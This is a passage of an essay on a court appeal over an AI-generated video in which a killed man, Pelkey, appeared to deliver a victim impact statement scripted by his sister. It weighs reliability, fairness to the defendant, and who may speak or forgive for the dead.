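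If she does read it, only the apparent speaker will change. A listener who hears "I believe in forgiveness" from Wales will know that she is imagining her brother's answer, and can weigh it as the opinion of someone who loved him and wants his killer to serve the maximum sentence. The script will be no better or worse as evidence of what Pelkey was like, but it will no longer seem to be a message from him.

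The new hearing will not clearly show how much the apparent speaker mattered, though, because Pelkey's face and laugh will also be missing. Those might have moved the judge whatever the script said. The judge has also already seen the video and cannot easily forget it.

The appeal judges ruled that the video was unreliable and that relying on it was unfair to the defendant, Horcasitas. They did not have to decide whether anyone can speak or forgive for the dead. A judge who thought that families can forgive on behalf of the dead could have agreed with the ruling, because Horcasitas was still entitled to know that the forgiveness came from the family. A judge who thought that only the dead man could forgive might have let the sentence stand, reasoning that the video was openly the sister's work and did little harm. The ruling is therefore not evidence for Darwall's view of the victim's authority,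 although the judges drew a distinction he would recognise between what other people believe about a man and what the man himself has said.

The ruling is also a limited guide to statements that an AI system composes, because Wales wrote this script and it was her imaginings that the judges found unreliable. Foote worries that families will next give a model a dead person's emails and text messages and ask it to write the statement. Such a model might one day predict a person's opinions better than their sister can. That would weaken the objection about reliability, but the statement would still be the model's rather than the dead person's.

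Wales can at least answer for what she reads. The judge could ask her how she knows what her brother would have thought, or whether he would have forgiven Horcasitas. She has already told Martinson that she thinks her brother would have forgiven him, but that the choice was her brother's.
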